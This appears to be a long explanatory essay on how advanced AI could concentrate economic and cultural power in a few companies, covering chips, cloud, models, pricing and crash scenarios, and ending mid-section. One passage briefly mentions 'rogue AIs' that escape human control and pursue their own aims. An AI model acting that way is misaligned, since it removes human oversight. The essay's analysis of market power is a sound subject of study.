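# How advanced AI could concentrate economic and cultural power in companies, and what could limit it

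## What does it mean for AI to concentrate power in companies?

Power becomes more concentrated when fewer actors can get the outcomes they want, even when others resist. Artificial intelligence (AI) could concentrate power in companies because the most capable systems cost so much to build that only a handful of firms build them, yet a very large number of people and businesses use them. Most of these uses rely on a foundation model, a large AI model that a company trains once at high cost and then applies to many tasks. The companies that build the most capable models at a given time are called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

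*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gave an early warning that AI could entrench corporate power "at the expense of the public good". It described companies that use AI to persuade customers to spend more than is good for them, and companies whose political influence drowns out citizens' voices. A company can be very good at selling but poor at lobbying, or the reverse, so it helps to define "power" before asking how much of it a company could get.

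### Power, and its extreme form

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the likelihood that one party to a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs adapt this in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, where an actor has power if it can bring about the results it wants even when others resist. Resistance is the most important part of the definition for companies. A shop shows its power when it gets its way over the objections of a customer, a rival or a regulator. It doesn't show power by stocking what its customers want, even though it gets the outcome it wants, because nobody is resisting.

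Plenty of ordinary power fits that definition, so Stead and Hobbs call a case "extreme" only when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to disempower most people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched.

A company could gain power by having better models than anyone else, whether it builds that lead slowly or gains it suddenly because AI has begun to speed up AI research. It could also own the chips and data centres that everyone else needs. Giving everyone access to a technology does not by itself spread the power that comes from it. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its systems widely available and still captures almost all of the economic benefit because of how the market is structured.

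In their account, disempowerment can be political, economic, military or "epistemic", meaning that people lose control over how they come to know and believe things. The economic version is closest to companies as they exist now. In this version, a firm controls AI services that governments and industries depend on, and uses that position to dictate terms.

Power is entrenched when those who hold it can no longer be effectively challenged or replaced. Heads of state have always needed generals and officials, and chief executives have needed boards, managers and staff, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do their work, their refusal no longer constrains the people in charge. Other writers have developed this idea into the argument about "gradual disempowerment". Stead and Hobbs add a simpler mechanism, dependence, in which a society may keep a supplier it dislikes because the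 alternatives have disappeared.

No company met all three conditions in December 2026. The entrenchment condition is also hard to test, because nobody can be sure that a company's position is beyond challenge until someone has challenged it and failed. Most of the available evidence is therefore about how companies acquire power, and any conclusion that they would keep it permanently is an inference.

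### Size, market power and setting terms

A company can be large without having market power, and it can have market power without setting terms for a whole society. Public argument about "big tech" tends to treat these three things as one.

No company has revenue as high as 1% of world GDP, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The largest company in its comparison is the retailer Walmart, with revenue of $680 billion against a world GDP of $110 trillion, or about 0.6%. Even this overstates Walmart's share of the world economy, because its revenue includes the money it passes on to suppliers, while GDP counts only the value added at each step. A company's share could grow quickly if AI did much of the world's work. 80,000 Hours puts spending on human labour at roughly $50 trillion a year, so a company that collected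 a little over 2% of that sum for AI labour would have revenue above 1% of world GDP.

Market power is a seller's ability to keep prices above cost, or terms worse than competition would allow, without losing its customers. The chip designer Nvidia is the obvious candidate. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its third fiscal quarter of 2027, which ended in October 2026. At that rate it would take in about $460 billion a year, well short of Walmart's revenue. But its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold, was 74.8%, and its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is a profit of about 56 cents on every dollar of revenue. Market power would produce profits like these, but high margins alone don't prove it. Gross margin leaves out research costs, and a shortage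 can push prices well above cost for a while even where no seller dominates. Margins that stay this high after rivals have had time to build more would be stronger evidence.

Companies can also set terms for a society, which need not involve a price. The philosopher Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when smartphones seemed to offer a way to trace who had been close to an infected person. To work well on iPhones and Android phones, a tracing app had to use a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had developed. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy by avoiding a central database of people's contacts. Without that database, the protocol could not support the human contact tracers who worked for health authorities. Lazar leaves open whether this was the right balance, but he objects that two companies chose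 it for everybody when the health authorities of democratic countries should have done so.

### Cultural power

Companies can also have cultural power, the ability to shape what many people see, say, value and believe. In Lazar's general account of power, one party can act on another by changing how well their life goes, their options, or their beliefs and desires. Cultural power works mostly through beliefs and desires. Lazar measures power by its degree, scope and concentration, and everyday uses of software provide an example of each.

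The degree of power is how strongly and dependably it affects a person. An advertisement that someone scrolls past has a low degree of power over them. An AI assistant that answers a medical question in a single paragraph has a higher degree, because the reader may never come across what it left out.

Scope is how much of a person's life a company's power covers. If someone asks an AI assistant only for recipes, the company that makes it has influence over what they cook. If they also ask about the news, which school to choose for their children and how to word a difficult letter to a friend, the scope is much wider, even if each answer influences them no more than a recipe did.

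Concentration, for Lazar, is how many people one actor has power over. His example is the social media feed. When Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk decides that Facebook or Twitter should adjust its recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, that one decision reaches a vast number of people. (Lazar is counting the people subject to an actor, whereas concentration of power in the wider sense concerns how few actors hold it. The two usually rise together.)

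A low degree of power can still matter if the concentration is high. Lazar imagines an evenly divided electorate in which somebody can nudge each voter by a fraction of a per cent. Suppose there are ten million voters and a feed raises each one's chance of voting for a given party by half a percentage point. No individual would notice, but that party's expected lead would be 100,000 votes. Whether real feeds and assistants have effects that large is an empirical question.

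Companies can exercise this power without bad intentions. A search engine, for example, has to put some result first. Lazar writes that during the pandemic the platforms seemed, on the whole, to want to lead people to authoritative sources. But they still had to decide which sources were authoritative, and he argues that there is no neutral way to do that. A company's good intentions can also end when its management changes, as Twitter's change of ownership in 2022 showed.

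Stead and Hobbs locate the harm in the use of power to disempower others. Lazar differs from them, at least in emphasis. He holds that good results are not enough to justify power, and that the people who exercise it must also follow fair procedures and have the proper authority. On his view, a company that shaped public opinion wisely would still have to explain who had put it in charge. A reader who cares only about outcomes will worry less about the present situation than Lazar does, and this disagreement underlies many arguments about regulation.

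### The AI stack in late 2026

The firms that might gain such power work in different parts of the AI industry. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, divides the industry into five layers: chips, cloud computing, data, foundation models and applications. Together, these layers make up the AI stack. The account below uses this division.

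The chips that perform the calculations are at the bottom. Nvidia's products made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. Nvidia designs its chips but depends on other companies to make them, mainly Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Google, the main exception to Nvidia's lead, designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that, largely because of these chips, Google had more computing capacity for AI at the end of 2025 than any other company. This capacity, which includes both chips and data centres, is called "compute".

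Cloud companies rent out chips that they install in data centres. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Anthropic (2%) and SpaceX (3%), which had acquired the AI developer xAI, entered the top ten for the first time. These shares include a lot of ordinary business computing. For AI chips alone, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. Stead and Hobbs put the share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone at over two thirds, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate.

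The data layer has no clear leader. Developers trained earlier models largely on text that anyone could collect from the internet. As that supply runs short, Gambacorta and Shreeti expect companies with their own user data, such as Google (Gmail), Meta (Facebook) and Microsoft (LinkedIn), to gain an advantage. They also note that extra data may bring diminishing returns in some uses, so the advantage could be slight.

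OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are at the frontier of foundation models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists them with Meta and SpaceXAI as five leading developers, and compares how much compute each was using in December 2025. The median estimate was equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips for OpenAI and about 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, but the error ranges are so wide that either could have been ahead. In China, Alibaba and Tencent build their own models.

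Applications are the products people use directly, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI has the most users, at around one billion. This is also the easiest layer for a small firm to enter, because the firm can build on another company's model.

*The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) identifies 1,246 companies that produce AI across 32 economies, but the same few companies are present in most or all of the five layers: Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, as well as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in China. Economists call one company's ownership of several layers vertical integration.

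OpenAI and Anthropic lead in models but own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from cloud providers, some of which sell competing models. SpaceX, which also develops frontier models, rents out capacity to Anthropic and Google. A provider that competes with its customers could in principle raise its prices or refuse to renew their contracts. This would be foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out by denying them an input or a route to customers. But the provider also earns a great deal from those rivals, and Frost and colleagues describe the competition among the giants as fierce. Leading one layer of the industry therefore doesn't mean controlling all of it, and measured concentration differs a good deal between layers.

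### Coups and runaway systems

Concentration of power in companies is often discussed alongside two other dangers. One is a coup, in which a small group uses AI, such as military systems loyal only to that group, to seize a government. 80,000 Hours distinguishes such "power grabs" from economic forces and from interference with what people know. A company could gain power in either of these other two ways legally, through sales, contracts and lobbying. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, described such an outcome, in which elections in the United States continue and voters choose whoever offers the nicest material benefits, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. The other danger is that AI systems escape human control and pursue their own aims, which Hendrycks and colleagues classify as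 "rogue AIs". When power concentrates in a company, by contrast, the systems may be working exactly as their owner intends. These dangers can overlap. Wealth can pay for a power grab, and Lazar suspects that as people come to rely on models nobody fully understands, some of the companies' power will pass to the systems themselves.

That leaves two questions. How could a company's lead in AI grow into lasting power over markets, people's beliefs and the rules companies are supposed to obey? And what could limit that power while others can still contest it?

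## Will the business of building AI end up in a few companies?

Economists began to debate this question soon after ChatGPT appeared. The economist Anton Korinek and the researcher Jai Vipra argued in every version of their paper that high fixed costs push this market towards a few firms, though each version described more competition than the last. When they circulated the first version in September 2023, a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4, was well ahead of the rest. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (April 2024) described two leaders, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By the time they revised the paper again as *Concentrating Intelligence* (November 2024), 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4.

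### Training costs and the advantage of size

Korinek and Vipra separate three kinds of cost: a large fixed cost to train a foundation model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each use, and a low variable cost each time the model answers a request, known as inference. They cite estimates of $100 million for training GPT-4 and $630 million for Google's Gemini, released in 2023. Spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If that continued, they calculated, a single model could cost more than $1 trillion before the end of the decade. They call this a naive extrapolation, and growth would have to slow once training took up a noticeable part of the economy.

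A fixed cost weighs less on a company that sells more. If F is the cost of training, q is the number of tasks the company sells and c is the cost of running the model for one task, then:

average cost per task = F/q + c

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two companies each spend $10 billion to train equally good models, and each model costs 5 cents a task to run.

| Seller | Training cost (F) | Tasks sold (q) | F/q | c | Average cost |
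| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | $10 billion | 100 billion | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.15 |
| Small | $10 billion | 10 billion | $1.00 | $0.05 | $1.05 |

At a price of 30 cents a task, the large seller makes $15 billion and the small one loses $7.5 billion. The small seller can't make a profit at that price by running its model more efficiently, because its average cost would be $1.00 a task even if running the model were free. The large seller can put its $15 billion into training the next model. It can also raise q without paying F again, since the same model can copyedit, check computer code and plan a holiday. Economists call this an economy of scope.

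The handicap matters less when running costs are high relative to training costs. If each task cost $5 to run, because an AI agent (a system that takes actions for a user) worked on it for a long time, the two averages would be $5.10 and $6.00. A small firm with a slightly better product could still compete. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), notes that agents use far more computation per task than chatbots do. The shift to agents could therefore weaken the advantage of spreading training costs over many tasks, although the OECD also sees economies of scale in running models.

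The extreme case is a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. The two sellers above spend $20 billion on training between them, but one could have served all their customers with $10 billion of training. In *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib illustrate the problem with a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If someone builds a second, the two will undercut each other until the price equals the cost of making one more ball, and neither will earn back what it cost to build.

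Korinek and Vipra report that in late 2024 the prices of the leading AI models barely covered the variable cost of running them. Customers were therefore paying almost none of the cost of training. Such low prices are good for customers, but a developer without rich investors or a rich parent company can't fund training this way for long.

### Scarce chips and data centres

Even a company with $10 billion still needs to secure enough chips. Korinek and Vipra expected compute to remain the bottleneck, which would leave a few well-funded developers selling the best models while many others competed to sell weaker ones. The OECD explains that this bottleneck is slow to clear because new chips take years and a lot of money to develop, supply responds slowly to higher prices, and manufacturers improve with practice, which keeps the established ones ahead. Customers have also written their software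 for the chips they already own, so switching suppliers means rewriting some of it.

According to figures the OECD cites, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in 2023, and the three largest cloud companies had 74% of the world cloud market. The 2026 shares given earlier are lower, at 83% for Nvidia and a combined 61% for the three cloud companies. The difference isn't enough to establish a trend, because the estimates come from different sources and may define the markets differently. Both markets remain far more concentrated than most.

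Capital is concentrated too. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and a forecast in the same OECD brief puts their 2026 spending at $660 billion. When chips or electricity run short, a company that owns its data centres keeps working while a newcomer has to wait. The OECD expects rising energy costs and tighter credit to widen the gap between established companies and newcomers.

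High prices attract competitors. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google's chips challenged Nvidia's near-monopoly. But Google was one of the richest companies in the world, and the realistic entrants in chips are mostly firms that are already very large.

### Learning from users

Search engines and social networks grew partly because more users produced more data, which improved the product and drew still more users. If AI works the same way, a small early lead could become impossible to overcome.

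Goldstein and Salib think this has stopped being the main source of progress. Until late 2024, they write, developers improved their models mostly by training them on more text and other human-made material. Since then the most important method has been reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems in a virtual environment that can check its answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. A developer would then need engineers who can build good environments more than it needs a billion chatbot users.

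This is persuasive for mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer, but less so for advice, teaching or writing, where success depends largely on what the user thinks of the result. A developer whose agents work inside thousands of companies also sees which tasks come up and where the agents fail, and that could help it decide which environments to build. So the value of user data has probably fallen, but outsiders can't easily tell by how much.

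Customers learn as well, which can tie them to a supplier. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with a mathematical model of three firms over two periods. An established developer licenses its AI model to a company that builds an application on it. In the second period, a new developer offers a competing model. By then the application company has learned where the first model tends to fail, how to word instructions for it and how to test its output. Some of this knowledge is useless with another model, so the company would have more to learn if it switched, even to a model that is just as good.

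The established developer chooses its fee and how open to be, meaning how much information and how many tools it publishes to help others adapt its model. If the customer gains little knowledge that is specific to the model, the developer does best to be fully open, charge a high fee and let the customer leave later. Xu and colleagues call this "Harvest". If the customer gains more of this model-specific knowledge, the developer does best to "Defend" by keeping the fee high but publishing less, because published tools also make the rival's model easier to adopt. If the customer gains still more, the developer does best to "Dominate" by charging a low fee so that the customer uses the model heavily, builds up experience with it and stays.

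The last strategy makes the evidence on prices harder to interpret, because a low price can reflect either fierce competition or an investment in customers who will later find it hard to leave. The analysis is theoretical, and Xu and colleagues don't estimate how strong this learning is in practice. They find that the developer has more trouble keeping customers who can take their experience to another model.

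### Owning several layers

Korinek and Vipra give two reasons why vertical integration can be good for customers. A company that owns several layers of the AI stack can lower its costs, because it doesn't pay another firm's profit margin at each step. It also doesn't have to worry that a supplier will exploit its dependence. They weigh these benefits against the risk of foreclosure, in which an integrated company cuts off its rivals' access to supplies or customers.

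Contracts can have some of the same effects as ownership. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, it originally became the developer's exclusive cloud provider, and Google became a preferred provider for Anthropic. An article in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, drawing on a January 2025 report by US Federal Trade Commission staff, argues that such deals tie the most promising developers to the companies they might otherwise have displaced. The cloud company owns part of the developer, gets some of its investment back as payments for computing, and still has its own models to sell.

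Selling through several clouds makes a developer less dependent on any one of them. Anthropic, for example, sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This helps if one provider turns hostile, but offers little protection if all three raise their prices.

Integration could also hurt the companies that build applications. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) offers a formal model in which an AI provider gives worse access to applications that compete with its own, without cutting its prices below cost. The model assumes one dominant provider, but by the paper's own count, three major ones were selling to businesses in April 2026. A customer that gets poor service from one can switch to another, so this tactic is mainly a danger if the market for AI models has already become concentrated for some other reason.

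### AI that speeds up its maker's research

The most powerful force towards concentration may be the use of AI to do AI research. If a model can do this research, its maker can use it to build a better model sooner, then use the better model to do more research. Korinek and Vipra raised this possibility in a footnote in 2024, writing that a model that could improve itself without human input would cause the leader's advantages to snowball and create a large monopoly. Two years later, the OECD listed "self-improving AI capabilities" among the ordinary features of the market for foundation models.

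This force differs from the others because a company whose AI speeds up its research gains from having the better model, even if it sells that model to nobody. Economies of scale, by contrast, reward a company for having many customers, and a large enough investor can overcome that advantage by accepting losses for a few years.

### Imitation and open-weight models

However, copying is cheap, which makes concentration less likely. Goldstein and Salib count only three developers at the frontier, "maybe three and a half", but they also find a larger group whose models would have been at the frontier six months earlier, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in China. These followers spend a fraction of what the leaders spend.

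Two features of the technology help followers. First, each additional unit of compute improves a model less than the one before. If every tenfold increase in compute raises a model's ability by one step, a follower that uses a tenth as much compute is only one step behind. Second, researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so reaching any given level of ability costs less each year. In the invented example above, suppose a follower can match the large seller's model of six months ago for $500 million. If it sells 10 billion tasks, its average cost per task is 10 cents, made up of 5 cents for training and 5 cents for running the model. That is less than the large seller's 15 cents, even though the follower has a tenth of the customers.

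The follower's model is worse, and some customers need the best one. Goldstein and Salib also limit their claim to the market for models. They deliberately leave out chips, cloud computing and vertical integration, but a follower that trains cheaply still has to rent chips from someone.

Many of the followers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Any firm with enough chips can then host the same model without paying F, and the hosts compete on price and speed. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026) finds that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of comparable ability. An earlier working paper by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) reports that in late 2025, at least ten companies hosted each of 14 open models, while most closed models had a single seller. Closed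 models usually kept their starting price until a newer version replaced them, but prices for open models changed often and fell on average.

An open model also limits what its closed rivals can charge. If a developer raises its price too far, customers who don't need the best model can switch to an open one that costs a tenth as much.

New companies can also reach the frontier if they have enough money, though few people can spend that much. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the market was contestable for anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts".

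Companies may also stop giving their models away. Meta released its Llama models openly until 2025, then introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without releasing its parameters. Korinek and Vipra had argued that open releases made business sense for Meta. It earned its money from advertising, so free models cost it little, and as a latecomer it had few other ways to get noticed. A company in that position has less reason to release its models once it catches up. OpenAI moved partly in the other direction in August 2025 by adding open-weight models to its range, but it keeps its best models closed.

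*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) is the most optimistic. It predicts that AI will come to resemble the electricity grid, with many suppliers, prices close to cost and most of the benefit going to users. However, while power stations can compete with one another, the wires that carry their electricity are a textbook natural monopoly. AI models may likewise compete while a few companies control the chips and data centres they run on.

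### What the market data show

The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, using data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and records their prices. Over the same period, the number of active models that take in and produce text rose from 22 to 453.

The number of developers is a poor guide to how good their models are, so the OECD also measures what it calls the AI Economic Frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model offers the same quality for less money. The number of developers with a model there rose from 2 to 8 over three years, and a model usually stays on the frontier for only a few months. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

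These results are good for customers, with some qualifications. The index measures the price per token, which is a short piece of text. If that price falls by 80% but an agent uses ten times as many tokens, the job costs twice as much as before. Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic. The figures are consistent with that because they don't show how sales are divided among the firms, and three of 47 developers could take most of the revenue.

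Demirer and colleagues come closer to measuring actual use, with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. They find that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. This is a much larger fall than the OECD's, mainly because their figure tracks the cheapest model that can match GPT-4, whereas the OECD's index covers the market as a whole. The average price that customers paid per token stayed about the same during 2025 because they kept moving to better models.

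Leadership on OpenRouter changes quickly. According to the working paper, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60% of all tokens, and none of them existed in February.

From April 2025 to the end of the year, the number of companies that had developed closed models stayed at 10, while the number of open developers reached 75. Nearly all the new developers therefore entered at the cheaper end of the market. Most use was also at the cheaper end, or at least below the top. In December 2025, nine tenths of all tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on an intelligence index where the best model scored above 0.7. Programmers wanted models near the frontier, but people who needed translations were content with much weaker ones.

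OpenRouter probably exaggerates how much turnover there is elsewhere, because its customers use it to make switching easy. They are mostly young companies that build apps, and about half of the traffic is programming. Demirer and colleagues' working paper also has data on business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud, who seem to switch less. The share of these firms that used more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of the firms that used several models still sent more than 90% of their work to just one. They were trying out alternatives without relying on them, which fits Xu and colleagues' account of learning and lock-in.

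In the working paper, open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rises from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falls back to 25% by December. A later snapshot by the venture investor Tunguz puts it at 69.1%. Closed models probably still earn most of the money. If open models cost a tenth as much per token, 69% of the tokens would bring in only about 18% of the revenue. Even so, the cheap models limit what the leaders can charge.

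The most recent evidence on quality comes from Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. They study LM Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026 the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times. (On this scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes.)

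Raman and colleagues also calculate the "effective number" of developers in use on OpenRouter, which accounts for how evenly use is spread among them. They square each developer's share, add up the squares and divide one by the total. Four developers with 25% each give an effective number of 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the effective number is about 1.9. This measure rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026, so use spread out among developers as well as among models.

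Votes on LM Arena may understate the leaders' advantage, because a person reading two short answers can easily miss the difference between a model that can work on its own for a day and one that loses track of its task after an hour. Even so, the OECD, Demirer and colleagues, and Raman and colleagues use different methods and all find more competition among models than in 2024, so the fears of 2023 look premature on this point.

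### Would a crash leave the largest firms larger?

AI companies can't keep prices low and spending high indefinitely. In excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript* of an interview, the technology commentator Azeem Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. That is about a sixth of the $660 billion that forecasters expected five US companies to invest in 2026. The figures are not directly comparable, since data centres last for years and are also used for other work. But the gap shows that the investors are counting on much more demand in future.

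If demand for AI comes too late, some companies will run out of money. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the railroads could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. People tend to expect the opposite, that a crash would weaken the biggest companies.

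American railroads went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and construction peaked at nearly 5% of GDP in the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026). *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that the industry consolidated after the Panic of 1873. The banker J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt lines, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's track. This took some thirty years, so the crash of 1873 can't have been the only cause.

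The same could happen in AI because a crash would hurt some companies more than others. Developers that sell below their full cost depend on investors to pay for the next round of training. If the investors stop, these developers must sell themselves, merge or fall behind. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bear short-term losses that others can't, and are best placed to gain in the long run. These cloud companies would also know the developers' business well, because they supply the developers and in some cases own shares in them.

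Some large firms are less safe than that suggests. Investors long took comfort that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon were paying for much of the boom out of their profits. In testimony to the US Senate in June, West (2026) warned that the industry was coming to rely instead on complex and opaque financial instruments. A technology company with heavy debts might have to sell data centres in a crash, when it would rather buy them.

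The buyers could also come from outside the industry. In *What will an AI crash look like?*, the telecoms analyst Nandlall (2026) compares the present AI boom with the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s. He suggests that a crash could let utilities and infrastructure funds buy assets cheaply. If the new owners rented out computing capacity to anyone who could pay, small developers might find it easier to compete than before the crash. This depends on how well the assets keep their value. Buildings and power connections last for decades, but AI chips age quickly, and a fund that bought them cheaply would soon need to replace them.

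Open-weight models would also survive a crash, because nobody can repossess a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. The Princeton article suggests that later innovation could build on them, much as it has built on unused infrastructure after earlier busts. However, they would slowly go out of date if companies stopped releasing new ones.

Wheeler's argument is best read as a conditional claim that a crash would concentrate the industry if the largest firms survived it with money to spend and the authorities let them buy what they wanted. The first condition depends on how much those firms borrow before the crash, and competition law can affect the second.

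### Which layers are contested now

At the end of 2026, companies are competing hard over foundation models. A handful make the most capable models, none has kept the lead for long, and cheaper models follow within months. The market for applications is even easier to enter. Cloud computing has three dominant firms and a few serious challengers. Chips have the least competition of the four markets, and Nvidia's profits suggest that much of the money AI developers raise is spent on them. A new developer can challenge OpenAI, but it will usually depend on Nvidia or one of the cloud companies.

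AI-driven research could change this picture by widening the gap in quality between the leader and a follower, even if the follower is no further behind in time. Suppose a follower is always six months behind, and the leader's models improve by one step every six months. The follower is then one step behind, and many customers won't care. If AI makes the leader's research three times as fast and the follower is still six months behind, the follower's product is three steps worse and may no longer be an acceptable substitute.

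Whether this happens depends partly on what the leader sells. If it offers its best model to everyone, rival developers can use that model to speed up their own research. The OECD already worries about developers that give only selected customers access to their most capable models. Chips matter too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. A company with brilliant automated researchers but few chips would soon have more ideas than it could test. Faster research would therefore favour developers that also have a large supply of compute, the industry's scarcest resource.

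Concentration is less likely if each improvement in AI takes more research than the one before. Raman and colleagues show mathematically that such diminishing returns can let followers catch up, and their data fit that pattern. A developer that was ten points further behind the leader in a category, such as coding or creative writing, typically gained about five points more in that category with its next model. Up to September 2026, the leaders were not pulling away by this measure.

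But leaderboards rank only the models that developers let the public try. A company could keep its strongest model for its own research, sell a weaker one, and appear to be only slightly ahead. Rivals and regulators wouldn't learn the real gap until the company chose to release the better model, unless the law required it to tell them sooner.

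## How could AI companies gain power over the rest of the economy?

An AI developer could gain power over insurers, carmakers and hospitals by setting the price of a model they depend on, doing their work itself, or putting an AI agent between them and their customers. Without any of these, even the developer of the best model in the world might have little power over them. Economists and campaigners have described how each might happen, and there is now some evidence on how industries changed as they adopted AI.

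### What a dominant supplier could charge

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that buys all its AI from one foreign supplier. In one of its two sectors, many firms sell competing products and can replace their unskilled workers with AI. The workers who lose their jobs move to the other sector, where each additional worker adds less to output than the last, so wages fall.

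The supplier can charge a usage fee, which is a price for each unit of work the AI does, much like today's price per token. It can also charge an access fee, which is a fixed sum that a firm pays to use the AI at all, like an annual licence.

The usage fee raises the cost of everything the adopting firms make. The access fee adds to each firm's fixed costs, so fewer firms can survive. In the model, new firms enter until their profits just cover their fixed costs. If an access fee doubles those costs, the same national income supports half as many firms. Customers then have less choice and pay higher prices.

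In simpler models of automation, workers who have lost their jobs to a machine benefit when the machine becomes more expensive, because employers hire some of them back. Athey and Scott Morton instead assume that adoption is all or nothing, so a firm that has rebuilt its claims department around AI doesn't rehire a few clerks when the fee rises by 5%. Displaced workers can therefore suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". Their wages fall when cheap AI arrives, and if the supplier later uses its market power to raise the price, the things they buy cost more. This doesn't happen in every version of the model. When the sector that takes in these workers needs skilled and unskilled labour in nearly fixed proportions, a higher AI price can partly protect them.

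The supplier can't charge whatever it likes, because a firm can always go back to its old way of working. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest fees that firms will accept the "adoption frontier". If wages are taken as given, it is:

highest usage fee = c × (F/(F + a))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s

Here c is the cost of making one unit of the product without AI, s is the cost of the skilled labour still needed with AI, F is the firm's other fixed costs, a is the access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between competing products.

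As a made-up example, suppose each unit takes $4 of skilled and $6 of unskilled labour, AI replaces all the unskilled labour, and σ is 5.

| Access fee, as a share of other fixed costs | Highest usage fee per unit |
| --- | --- |
| None | $6.00 |
| 50% | $5.04 |
| 100% | $4.41 |

With no access fee, the supplier can set a usage fee equal to what the replaced workers would have cost. If a regulator thinks $6 is too much and caps the usage fee at $4.41, the supplier can add an access fee as large as all the firm's other fixed costs, and firms will still adopt the AI. Athey and Scott Morton therefore find that capping one fee shifts rents, the profits above what competition would allow, to the other. They conclude that a country would do better to regulate both.

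As more firms adopt AI, displaced workers' wages fall and hiring people again becomes cheaper. This limits what the AI supplier can charge, because its main competition is people who will work for very little. If the unskilled labour that a firm could use instead of AI falls in price from $6 to $5, the most the supplier can charge the firm to use its AI is also $5.

Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically sets its fees so high that firms gain almost nothing by adopting AI, and most of the savings go to the supplier. When that supplier is foreign, the money also leaves the country. A foreign supplier is a realistic assumption for most of the world, because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. They think it can also be a useful approximation for a country with its own AI companies, if those companies' profits don't circulate widely.

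The assumption of a single supplier is less realistic. Developers still compete hard over models, as the OECD found, so none could charge $6 for long if a rival offered an equally good model for $3. The results are best read as a warning of what could happen if that competition faded. Competition might also be weaker in small countries than it looks globally, since not every provider will invest in adapting its products for them.

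The limit on fees could also loosen over time. Athey and Scott Morton point out that a country may lose production that is costly to rebuild, and some of its bargaining power with it. In the example above, suppose that after ten years few people remember how to process claims without AI, so the old method would cost $15 a unit instead of $10. With no access fee, the supplier could now charge up to $11, even if its product had not improved.

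### How large could one firm become?

An AI developer might also do its customers' work itself. The usual reason to doubt that one company could do everybody's work is that large organisations are hard to run. People spend more time in meetings, information gets lost when work passes between teams, and departments pursue their own goals.

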